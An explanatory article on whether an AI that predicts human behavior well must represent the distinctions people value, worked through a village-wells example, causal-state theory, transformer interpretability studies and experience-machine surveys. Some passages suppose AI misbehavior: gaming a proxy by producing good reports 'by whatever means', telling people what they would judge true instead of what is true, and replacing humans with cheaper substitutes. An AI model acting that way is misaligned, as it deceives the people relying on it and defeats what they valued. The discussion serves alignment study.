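# Whether predicting human behavior forces an AI to represent the distinctions humans value

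## The argument and its three premises

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do what people want. One question in the field is whether a system that becomes very good at predicting people will, for that reason alone, come to represent the distinctions they care about, such as whether a friend is sincere or faking, whether an animal suffers, or whether someone kept a promise or only seemed to. According to one argument, all such distinctions eventually show up in what people do and say, so a system that predicts people accurately has to represent them. If the argument is right, a system acquires a good part of an understanding of human values just by learning to predict people. Otherwise, it could predict human behavior very well without representing some distinction that people care about deeply.

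Suppose that donors in one country pay for village wells in another and never travel to see them. Once a year, each donor receives a report on her well and decides whether to renew her gift. The well either works or is broken, and the report is either good or bad, so there are four possible states of the world. The report usually matches the well's condition, but a contractor may send in a good report on a broken well to get paid, or a clerk may mix up two villages and file a bad report on a working well.

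Donors care whether the wells work, and would feel cheated if they found out a report was fake. But they decide whether to renew based on the reports, because the reports are all they see.

The argument has three premises:

1. If people value a distinction, it makes a difference to their behavior.
2. An accurate predictor of behavior must keep whatever makes a difference to it.
3. Keeping it amounts to representing the valued distinction.

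Conclusion: an AI that models people well represents what they value.

A *distinction* is a way of sorting possible states of the world into groups, such as "the well works" and "the well is broken". It is a *valued distinction* if people care which side is actual, whether or not they can tell. "Behavior" includes speech and what people would do in circumstances that could arise, so the first premise is less demanding than it looks. A donor who has never heard of a broken well still responds to the difference if she would complain on hearing of one. The second premise concerns the information a predictor has, and the same question applies to a predictor of the weather. The third premise goes further because it concerns content, or what the system's internal states are about. A system might keep some quantity that rises and falls with the state of the well without that quantity being about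 the well.

### World models and latent variables

A *world model* is the internal description that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. In mathematical work it is usually a probability distribution. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) writes it as a joint distribution over observables and *latent variables*, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. The latent variables explain why the observables are correlated. For instance, a donor may notice that one bad report tends to follow another. If she explains this by supposing that a broken well caused both, the state of the well is a latent variable in her model.

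Another donor might explain the same pattern by supposing that some villages have a strict inspector. If the two donors assign the same probabilities to every sequence of reports, no report will ever show which of them is right. Wentworth and Lorell connect this difficulty with the philosopher W. V. Quine, who popularized the idea that models can make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structures. Therefore, one cannot tell what a system represents just from how well it predicts.

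Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's observable variables as those it has immediate access to at the moment of a decision, and counts all others as latent. In the paper's historical example, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet remained latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Similarly, the state of the well is latent for the donor and observable for the villager who draws water from it. Latency also depends on what an agent can work out from its data. In another of the paper's examples, a drone streams its laser measurements to a human operator, but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

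Most of what people value lies among the latent variables, as Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer, and not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about how these things really are, not about their own estimates. For example, a donor wants a well to work, which is different from wanting to believe that it works. An awkward consequence is that people can care about variables that correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. That person's model distinguishes happy ghosts from unhappy ones, although neither exists.

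### Ontologies and merging

An *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. A donor's ontology contains wells and reports. An AI's might contain those too, or individual water molecules, or statistical features of donors' bank transfers that no human language has a word for. *The AI is the model* uses the phrase "native ontology" for the world model that an AI predicts best with, and points out that a person's wish to go to the gym is not any specific state of that model.

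A model *merges* two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, when it gives them exactly the same description. If *g*(*s*) is the model's description of *s*, this means that *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s′*). Four ways of describing the wells show the possibilities.

| Ontology | How it groups the four states | Is "works" separate from "broken"? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Each of the four states on its own | Yes |
| Well only | Works (either report); broken (either report) | Yes |
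| Report only | Good report (either well); bad report (either well) | No |
| Checked good reports | Works with good report; broken with good report; bad report (either well) | Only where the report is good |

One ontology is *finer* than another if it draws every distinction the other draws and at least one more; the other is then *coarser*. The full ontology is finer than the well-only ontology, and anyone with the full description can recover the well-only one by ignoring the report. Two ontologies are *cross-cutting* if each draws distinctions that the other merges, as the well-only and report-only ontologies do. The well-only ontology separates a working well from a broken one when both have good reports, but merges two working wells when one has a good report and the other a bad one. The report-only ontology does the reverse. Neither description can be recovered from the other, so someone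 with only the report-only description can't determine the state of the well.

The last row of the table shows that merging can be partial. A system with that ontology would look competent in any test that used only good reports. It would fail on bad reports because it could not tell a clerk's mistake from a dry well.

Merging also differs from being unsure. A donor with a good report may not know whether her well works, but her model represents both possibilities. She can put a probability on each, pay an inspector to find out, and turn out to be wrong. A report-only model contains nothing about wells, so it cannot represent the question of whether one works, even if it attaches great confidence to every prediction.

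People disagree about how far the ontologies of real AI systems cut across human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, offered a guess in a comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He was much less sure about finding a distinct concept of "easy to understand", because what is easy to understand depends on the mind in question. An AI might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, and have no general category that matches the human one. He allowed, though, that "easy to understand" might be general enough for a match to exist. On this view, the risk of cross-cutting is greatest for concepts whose boundaries depend on facts about human minds, and Yudkowsky counted human values among these.

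### Origin and importance of the argument

The argument goes back to Wentworth, who claimed in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that any model of the real world with enough general predictive power will have human values embedded in it, since it has to predict the people who hold those values. He treated finding the values inside the model as a separate and harder problem, and gave the hopeful path in his essay only about a 10 percent chance of working in the short term. Later, in a comment on *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay about whether different minds converge on the same concepts, he said that his confidence applied to the inputs to human values, meaning the things that people care about, and that he was less certain about the values themselves. The three premises follow this narrower version. They concern the difference between a working and a broken well, and leave aside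 how much a donor would pay to have a working well rather than a broken one.

The idea is intuitively appealing, and one researcher recalled in *Training human models is an unsolved problem* having believed that the right sort of human model would learn human values automatically if trained for predictive accuracy. The researcher later came to suspect that no such model exists, because any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people by some method that humans do not use.

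The question matters because no one can direct a system toward a distinction that its model lacks. Suppose a goal gives a score *u* to each description in the model. If *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s′*), then *u*(*g*(*s*)) = *u*(*g*(*s′*)) for any *u*. An AI with the report-only ontology therefore has to give a broken well with a good report the same score as a working well with a good report. Changing the goal does not help as long as the model stays the same. Further training might change the model, but we would need a reason to think it would add the missing distinction.

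de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a closely related case, in which an agent replaces its ontology and has to carry its old goal over to the new one. He proposed a map that takes each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old. The agent then scores a new state by averaging the old scores over that distribution. His test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search procedure found a map that matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle square almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The goal survived intact, with a score of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.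 Had the goal been to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new middle square a score of about one half, for no reason that the original goal supplies.

The wells are a worse case. A goal might give 1 to a working well and 0 to a broken one. To translate that goal into the report-only ontology, any map of de Blanc's kind has to send "good report" to a single mixture of "works" and "broken", and "bad report" to another. If the first mixture gives more weight to "works", good reports get the higher score, and the AI now has a reason to bring about good reports by whatever means. The goal no longer includes the distinction the donors valued, although nobody changed the goal on purpose.

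In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considered an extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation into a powerful AI's ontology. Full alignment with human values would then be impossible, and so would reliable instruction following, because the AI could not represent what the words in an instruction mean. Even an AI with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that needed fewer resources and that no person would call human.

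If the argument from prediction to representation is sound, it would remove one obstacle to alignment but leave open what the system does with the distinction, because a system can represent a distinction without caring about it. The contractor who fakes good reports must know which wells are broken, and probably keeps better track of them than any donor does, but he cares about getting paid. Engineers would also still have to find the distinction inside the system. As Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* observes, we might know precisely what diamonds are and still not know how to find them in an agent's model of its environment.

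Each of the three premises faces an objection. First, some distinctions people value may not show up in their behavior. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) notes that people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions. Second, a predictor may represent only the differences people can observe. A model of donors, for example, might represent the reports they read about wells but not the wells themselves. Third, a system may track what people believe rather than what is true. Friedl and colleagues describe this danger for AI systems that are meant to answer honestly but learn to give the answers humans would judge true.

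## What an accurate predictor of behavior has to keep

The second premise is that an accurate predictor of behavior must keep every distinction that affects that behavior. This is provably true of a perfect predictor. Whether it is true of an imperfect one depends largely on how much the distinction affects behavior and on what else the system has to predict.

### Predictive equivalence

Suppose a predictor receives a complete description of the state of the world, *s*, and has to give the probability of each human behavior *b*. Let *P*(*b* | *s*) be the true probability of *b* in state *s*. Two states *s* and *s′* are *predictively equivalent* if *P*(*b* | *s*) = *P*(*b* | *s′*) for every behavior *b* that the predictor has to predict.

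The predictor replaces *s* with its own description, *g*(*s*), and makes a forecast, *q*(*b* | *g*(*s*)), from that description alone. The predictor is perfect if its forecast equals *P*(*b* | *s*) for every *b* and *s*.

- A perfect predictor must separate any two states that are not equivalent. Suppose it merges *s* and *s′*, so that *g*(*s*) = *g*(*s′*). Then *P*(*b* | *s*) = *q*(*b* | *g*(*s*)) = *q*(*b* | *g*(*s′*)) = *P*(*b* | *s′*) for every *b*, which means that the two states were equivalent after all.
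- A perfect predictor may merge any states that are equivalent. It can give them all one description and forecast the probabilities that they share.

Grouping states by predictive equivalence therefore gives the coarsest description that still allows perfect prediction. Every other description that does so either has the same groups or splits them further. Statisticians call the coarsest description a *minimal sufficient statistic*. It is sufficient because it loses nothing relevant to the prediction, and minimal because it can be computed from any other sufficient description.

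Prediction forces a model to keep a distinction humans value only if every pair of states on opposite sides of it differs in the probability of some behavior. If even one pair does not, a perfect predictor can represent both states in that pair the same way.

For the village wells, suppose that donors renew with probability 0.8 after a good report and 0.2 after a bad one. Suppose also that audits expose 5 percent of the broken wells that have good reports, and that a donor who learns of such a failure renews with probability 0.2. The chance of renewal for a broken well with a good report is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

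| State | Renewal without audits | Renewal with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Works, good report | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Broken, good report | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Works, bad report | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Broken, bad report | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without audits, a perfect predictor of renewals can use the report-only ontology, which reduces the four states to two, good report and bad report. With audits, it must also separate working wells from broken ones when the report is good. It can still merge them when the report is bad, although the donors care whether the wells work in either case.

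### Causal states

A real predictor seldom receives the state of the world and must instead work from a history of observations. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved the corresponding result for histories that are sequences of discrete symbols whose statistics do not change over time. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics and statistics that measures how much structure a process has by what one must remember to predict it.

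Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if every possible future has the same probability after either one. One can find the causal states by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, and so on without end. Shalizi and Crutchfield write that the resulting states "record every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)".

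They proved that no other grouping of histories leaves less uncertainty about the future, and that any grouping that does equally well must match or subdivide the causal states. This is because a group containing histories from two causal states can only give a blend of their forecasts, and a blend of different forecasts is more uncertain than those forecasts are on average. The only exceptions are sets of histories with probability zero, which a predictor can mishandle without predicting any worse. The causal states are therefore the coarsest grouping that predicts optimally, as *What Is a Macrostate?* states. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers in several fields arrived at this grouping independently, including in reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn from rewards.

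A broken well may have little effect on the next renewal but a larger one on the next ten. If auditors expose 5 percent of the remaining broken wells each year and nobody repairs them, they will have exposed about 40 percent after a decade. A system that has to predict a decade of renewals therefore gains more from knowing whether the well is broken than one that predicts a single renewal.

The predictor cannot distinguish two wells with identical histories, even if only one of them works. At best, it can keep an accurate probability that each one works.

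### Small effects on behavior

The proofs concern perfect prediction, which requires keeping every distinction that changes the probability of a behavior, however slightly. A system with limited memory or training data can't keep them all, so the size of the change matters.

In the example with audits, suppose that 10 percent of the wells with good reports are broken. A model that merges working and broken wells will do best by forecasting the average renewal rate, 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.797. The standard measure of its remaining uncertainty is *entropy*. For an event with probability *p*, this is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), measured in bits. The comparison runs as follows:

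- Merging the wells leaves *H*(0.797) = 0.72789 bits of uncertainty per case.
- Keeping them apart leaves 0.9 × *H*(0.80) + 0.1 × *H*(0.77) = 0.72754 bits.

Keeping the distinction saves about 0.00035 bits per case, or roughly 0.05 percent of the total uncertainty.

Storing the distinction also takes memory. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory a set of states requires by the entropy of the states. Recording which wells with good reports are broken takes *H*(0.1), or about 0.47 bits per case. If one report in ten is bad, recording whether the report was good takes the same amount of memory but reduces uncertainty by about 0.10 bits per case, almost 300 times as much as recording which of those wells are broken. A system with memory for only one of the two should record whether the report was good.

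Limited data has a similar effect. Even a learner given the true condition of every well would need nearly 9,000 cases with good reports before a gap of 0.03 in the renewal rate reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. With fewer cases, it could reasonably treat the gap as noise.

How much the donors care affects these figures only through what they do when they learn of a failure. If broken wells made children ill, and every donor who learned of a failure stopped giving, renewal for a broken well with a good report would fall only to 0.76, and the saving would rise only to about 0.0006 bits. As long as auditors rarely expose failures, the distinction adds little to predictions of renewal, however outraged the donors who find out are. Where people conceal things successfully, distinctions of great moral weight are likely to have little predictive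 weight.

An imperfect predictor may still keep the distinction. A large system trained on enough data can represent many small effects, and this one may take little extra computation given what the system already represents. But high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee it, because a model could predict renewals almost perfectly by any ordinary standard without representing whether wells work.

### What else the model predicts

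Whether two states are predictively equivalent depends on the list of things to predict. Adding an item to the list can split a group of equivalent states but cannot merge groups, because states that give the same predictions for everything on the longer list also do so for the shorter one.

Suppose the model must also predict what each donor would do if an honest inspector visited her well tomorrow and told her the result. A donor who had received a good report would renew with probability 0.8 if the well worked and 0.2 if it did not. The distinction is now worth about 0.10 bits per question of this kind, compared with 0.00035 bits when audits are rare. The donors and their values are the same in both cases, but the model's task now includes situations in which they learn the truth more often.

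The list of what a model predicts can also include things other than human behavior. Training a model to predict water-meter readings or cholera cases strongly favors distinguishing working wells from broken ones, even where donors respond only to reports. This may apply to systems trained on large collections of text, since people write about pumps and diseases as well as donations. Predicting facts about wells, rather than donors' behavior, would then support the conclusion that the model represents what donors value. That support would cover only the valued distinctions that affect the additional things the model predicts.

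### Belief states in small transformers

Experiments with small neural networks test whether trained predictors keep what the theory requires. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by simple artificial processes. Each process moved at random among a few hidden states and emitted a symbol at each step. The training data contained only the symbols.

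An ideal observer of such a process would keep a *belief state*, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and update it after every symbol. The researchers calculated these belief states exactly, then tested whether linear regression could recover them from the network's internal activations.

One process had three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle, and the regression recovered the same fractal from the network's 64-dimensional activations. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the input sequences, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression had not simply imposed the fractal on the data.

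A second process, which tests merging more directly, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in their probabilities for later symbols. A network could merge these states without predicting the next symbol less accurately, but Shai and colleagues found that the network they trained kept them apart. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (*R*² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely (*R*² = 0.31).

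Their explanation is that a difference with no effect on the next symbol may affect a later one, so a network that discards it will eventually make worse predictions. However, the researchers could recover the distinctions only by combining activations from all four layers. Someone who looked only at the final layer would have concluded that the network merged the states.

The result has limits. The theorem about causal states implies that a recurrent network must retain everything relevant to the future to predict perfectly, because it carries a single running summary of the past. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols and recompute what it needs, so Shai and colleagues offered the same claim for transformers as a hypothesis, which their experiments supported. The processes they tested were tiny, with three to five hidden states. The belief states for real language would need more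 dimensions than the network has, so a network could keep them only in compressed form, and the theory does not yet establish what the compression would discard.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) extended these findings using random walks on a grid that had to reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time determine the odds of every future path, but predicting only the next step requires less information. Transformers trained on these walks represented position and time explicitly just after the attention stage, which gathers information from earlier steps. Later layers reduced this representation to roughly what the next step required. Recurrent networks predicted equally well without a separate stage of this kind, so how a network represents the information also depends on its architecture.

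*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found that pretrained language models build up representations of belief states while reading a sequence. Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for groups of features arranged like belief states. In its preliminary results, both prediction tests and direct interventions on the network supported that interpretation for only one group.

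### Orbits and Othello

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from a different kind of test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They took a network that already predicted well, trained it briefly on a small new task, and looked at how it generalized. If its knowledge was organized around the true state of the world, the network should have treated cases alike when they were in the same state and differently when they were not.

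Their first network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, learned to predict the positions of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an *R*² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

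Predictive equivalence explains part of this failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a perfect predictor of orbits can treat light and heavy planets alike, even though the forces on them differ. But it can't explain all of the failure. In the test that produced the formulas, the researchers had given the network two correct forces for each test system, which fixed the effect of the masses and left only the distance to vary. The failure also persisted when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

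How the network reads the data seems to matter too. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) varied how many past positions a transformer was given. With a long history, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, much as Kepler might have, but with a short one it computed forces from the most recent positions, as Newton's mechanics requires. Either method can therefore predict orbits well.

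The second test used Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's pieces. Different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, so a network can predict the legal moves for the current turn without distinguishing those boards. Vafa and colleagues assigned random labels to boards, trained networks on 100 examples at a time, and measured how well each network told different boards apart. On this scale, 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect separation. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern.

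This is partial merging, since a network that had merged the boards completely would have scored close to 0. When the researchers had a network reconstruct whole boards, the results often had some squares wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves. A separate test suggests that the loss was limited. The transformer identified which player had more pieces on the board with 95.6 percent accuracy, although this can't be worked out from the legal moves alone. The same network without the earlier Othello training reached 75.4 percent.

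Other studies have also recovered much of the board from such networks. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked an earlier Othello network and found that a linear readout could tell with 98.6% accuracy whether a square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. But a successful readout does not show that the network uses this information to choose moves. In experiments with game-playing models, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board that a readout recovers and the moves the model predicts.

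Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help to explain why networks keep these distinctions imperfectly. They compared Othello squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that do not, and found that the network represents the latter less accurately. They then retraced its training to see where the pressure to represent each kind of square came from. There are three possible sources:

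- *Direct learning*: the square helps to predict the next move.
- *Pre-caching*: the square helps to predict later moves, which draw on what the network computed earlier.
- *Circuit sharing*: the network applies the same parameters at every point in the game, so machinery that it develops for a square when the square matters also runs when it does not.

For squares that affected the next move, the combined influence of direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing had a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.1 to 19.1, in the researchers' units. For the other squares, it was 4.4 to 10.1. In that second group, direct learning contributed nothing detectable (−4.7 to 2.7), pre-caching contributed a little (0.6 to 3.1), and circuit sharing contributed the most (2.9 to 9.9).

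By analogy, a model might represent the condition of a well that received a good report because that condition sometimes affects later renewals, or because the model had already learned to represent condition for wells whose failures became public. Both are reasons to expect trained systems to retain more information than their immediate task requires, but they don't guarantee it, and they weaken as exposed failures become rarer in the training data.

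## How the things people value show in what they choose and say

The first premise is that the distinctions people value affect their behavior. It is strongest when behavior includes what people say and write and the effort they put into finding things out, as well as the choices they make.

### Paying to find out

People often pay to learn about things they can't see. Art buyers commission research into a painting's past owners, charities hire auditors, and families ask for autopsies that can't help the patient. The research doesn't change how the painting looks, so a buyer who cared only about its appearance would have no reason to commission it.

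Suppose a donor has a good report on the well she funds and is about to give $100, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the well is broken. If she wouldn't give to a broken well, an inspection would save her $100 one time in ten, so she should be willing to pay up to $10 for it. A donor who cared only about getting good reports would pay nothing. The two donors might respond to reports identically for years, but anyone predicting their spending on inspections would need to distinguish between them.

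People investigate for other reasons too. Research into a painting's history protects its resale price, and an autopsy may warn relatives of an inherited disease. Many people never investigate things they care about, because it costs too much or they would rather not know.

### What bets leave out

Choices can reveal less than they seem to, because they depend on both beliefs and values. Economists often infer what people believe from the bets they accept. Leonard Savage set out the classic theory behind this method in 1954. If a person's choices meet certain conditions, one can describe the person as maximizing expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. In a 1971 letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), Robert Aumann raised a difficulty using the case of a man whose wife is gravely ill.

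Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions of a case in which Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. Mr. Smith believes the operation has a 1/2 chance of success. But if his wife died, he would enjoy everything less, and each dollar would be worth half as much to him.

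A bet that pays *x* dollars if the operation succeeds is therefore worth *x*/2 to him, and a bet that pays *x* dollars if it fails is worth only 1/2 × *x*/2 = *x*/4. A second man, who values money equally in both cases and believes that the chance of success is 2/3, values the two bets at 2*x*/3 and *x*/3. The first man's valuations are always three quarters of the second's, so the two rank every set of bets in the same order. If Mrs. Smith relied on her husband's bets, she would conclude that he put her chance at 2/3 when he actually put it at 1/2.

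The same method works for any numbers. If we divide the value of money in each state by some positive number, multiply that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, every choice between bets stays the same. Economists call the underlying problem *state-dependent utility*, because the value of a payoff depends on which state occurs. In Baccelli's most extreme version, money would have no value to Mr. Smith after his wife's death, so he would have no reason to bet on failure at any odds and would look certain that she would live.

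Savage replied that the outcomes needed a fuller description. Mr. Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". But Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of attaching outcomes to states. Baccelli points out that this would include a bet that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed.

Baccelli prefers Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's approach, which adds a second set of questions. Mr. Smith ranks lotteries over combinations such as "$100 and she lives" and "$100 and she dies", with the chances stated in advance. Because his own beliefs play no part, his rankings show how much money is worth to him in each state. His bets gave a ratio of 2 to 1 for belief and value combined, and his rankings give 2 to 1 for value alone. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves 1 to 1, so he believes she has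 a 1/2 chance of living.

But no one can offer Mr. Smith a choice between his wife living and dying. He can only say which he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way, at least when the person has no influence over the event. The simplest alternative, asking him what he believes, also relies on speech.

A system that has to predict only Mr. Smith's bets can treat the two husbands as the same, because they would bet the same way. If it must also predict an honest answer to "What are her chances?", it has to distinguish them. But speech is also imperfect evidence of belief, since a husband who wants to comfort his wife might say "two in three" whatever he believed. Economists prefer bets partly because they want to find beliefs that people will act on.

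### The experience machine

Some distinctions that people value have so far appeared mainly in what they say. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that besides experiences they want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with reality. He later described a man whose happiness depends on deceptions he never detects. The man's friends only pretend to admire his work, his partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Nozick observed that few of us would wish such a life on our own children.

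Nozick's experience machine doesn't exist, so evidence of what people would choose comes from surveys. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students chose reality when asked Nozick's question.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine being told that they were already in an experience machine because of a mistake. *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes his wording: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." The students could stay and forget the conversation, or return to their real lives. One group read that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributed much of the reluctance to leave to *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference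 for keeping things as they are.

Weijers then tried to remove that bias by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. They had to say what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Two later surveys, which Weijers reported in the talk *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), offered respondents a place in a machine that contained no other real people.

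| Version of the choice | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already connected, real life in prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already connected, real life as a rich artist (De Brigard) | about 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| More enjoyable machine with no other real people (Weijers, 2019) | 140 | 42% |
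| The same, after family and friends have entered their own machines (Weijers, 2019) | 101 | 68% |

(Rowland gives 82 respondents for the first Boris survey, but Weijers's own notes give 77.)

The status quo effect explains only part of the variation. Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the first Boris version. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to clearing up distracting features of the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to removing the status quo.

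A preference for the status quo is also not always a bias. Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's students would have lost their relationships and familiar surroundings by leaving the machine, and that wanting to keep these is reasonable. The 2019 results fit this objection, since the machine became much more popular when staying in reality no longer meant staying with family and friends. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still gives weight to status quo bias and also mentions risk aversion.

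Someone may value both pleasure and reality and give up reality for enough pleasure, so even a majority choosing the machine would not show that people are indifferent to reality. As Rowland notes, this trade-off would explain why more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland's own survey is the most useful here because it removes the difference in happiness between the two lives, and 73 of the 81 respondents still chose real life for Boris.

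The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticizes that survey for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. The criticism is fair, but respondents also had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 indicated that it made no difference. A more serious limit is that when the two lives are equally happy, even a very slight preference for reality decides the choice. The survey therefore shows that most of these people care about the difference, but not how much.

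Respondents also did not always answer the question researchers meant to ask. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's survey had rejected some part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found evidence against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from such errors. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill in another survey, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent, although a pill that changes only how people feel would, unlike the machine, leave them in the real world.

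The first premise doesn't much depend on whether people prefer reality for their own sake or because they think they owe it to others. In both cases, they care which life is real, and that affects their answers. But a system that predicts the answers well must also represent the effects of wording, habit and attachment to family, so knowing what people would say about the machine is different from knowing how much they value reality.

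### Three strengths of the premise

Take two states on opposite sides of a valued distinction, such as a working well and a broken well that both have good reports. The claim that the distinction leaves a *behavioral trace* can mean any of the following:

1. **Actual behavior.** What people do now has different probabilities in the two states.
2. **Later behavior.** The probabilities will differ at some later time, even if they don't now.
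3. **Informed behavior.** People would act differently on learning that one state was actual than on learning that the other was.

The claim about actual behavior is easy to test by comparing renewals for working and broken wells that both have good reports. The claim is often false, because without audits the renewals don't differ.

The claim about later behavior is testable only if it includes a deadline, such as "renewals will differ within ten years." Without a deadline, no finite set of records could refute it. If ten years of records showed no difference, someone could still reply that an inspector might expose the broken wells in year eleven.

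Testing the claim about informed behavior requires informing people. A charity could inspect a random sample of wells, tell the donors what it found, and compare how many renewed. A survey is cheaper, but it measures only what people say they would do. For some distinctions, a survey is the only option. Telling a man in an experience machine where he is ends the deception he would have objected to, so any later test of his behavior is a test of a man who is no longer deceived.

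This third version is the most plausible, but it can easily become true by definition. Suppose the charity tells donors that the wells are broken, and the donors renew their donations as before. A defender of the premise could say that the donors didn't understand the news, didn't think about it clearly, or never valued working wells. Any of these might be true in a given case. But if the defender can always give one of these explanations, no result could count against the premise, because "valuing" a distinction would then just mean responding to it under whatever conditions produce a response.

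In surveys about the experience machine, support for the machine ranged from 10 to 87 percent, depending on what researchers told people and whom they asked about. Someone who could choose a survey version after seeing the results could find support for almost any view of what informed people want. The premise is therefore testable only if we say in advance what people will learn and what would count as a response. It also helps to consider only circumstances that could arise. For example, an inspector could visit a well, but no donor will ever know everything about every well. Even under this broad version of the premise, some valued distinctions may leave no trace.

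Choosing the weakest version has a drawback. Some distinctions would affect people only if they were better informed. These matter for prediction only if the task includes questions about what informed people would do, and even then the wording of the questions matters.

### Concept and instance

People write a lot about forgery, infidelity and fraud, including kinds they have never encountered. Donors' letters will include complaints about fake reports, so a model that learns to predict the letters will have to predict that donors object when a well with a good report is broken, but not when it works. The model then has the *concept* of a broken well with a good report. Knowing the *instance* means knowing whether a particular well fits that description.

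Consider two questions about a donor who has received a good report:

- If an honest inspector told her that her well was broken, would she renew?
- If an honest inspector visited her well tomorrow and told her what he found, would she renew?

With the renewal rates used earlier, the answer to the first question is "yes" with probability 0.2, whether or not the well is broken. The model needs the concept to answer, but information about the well's state would not improve its answer. The answer to the second question depends on that state. A model given only the fact that 10 percent of wells with good reports are broken would have to answer 0.74 for every such donor (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

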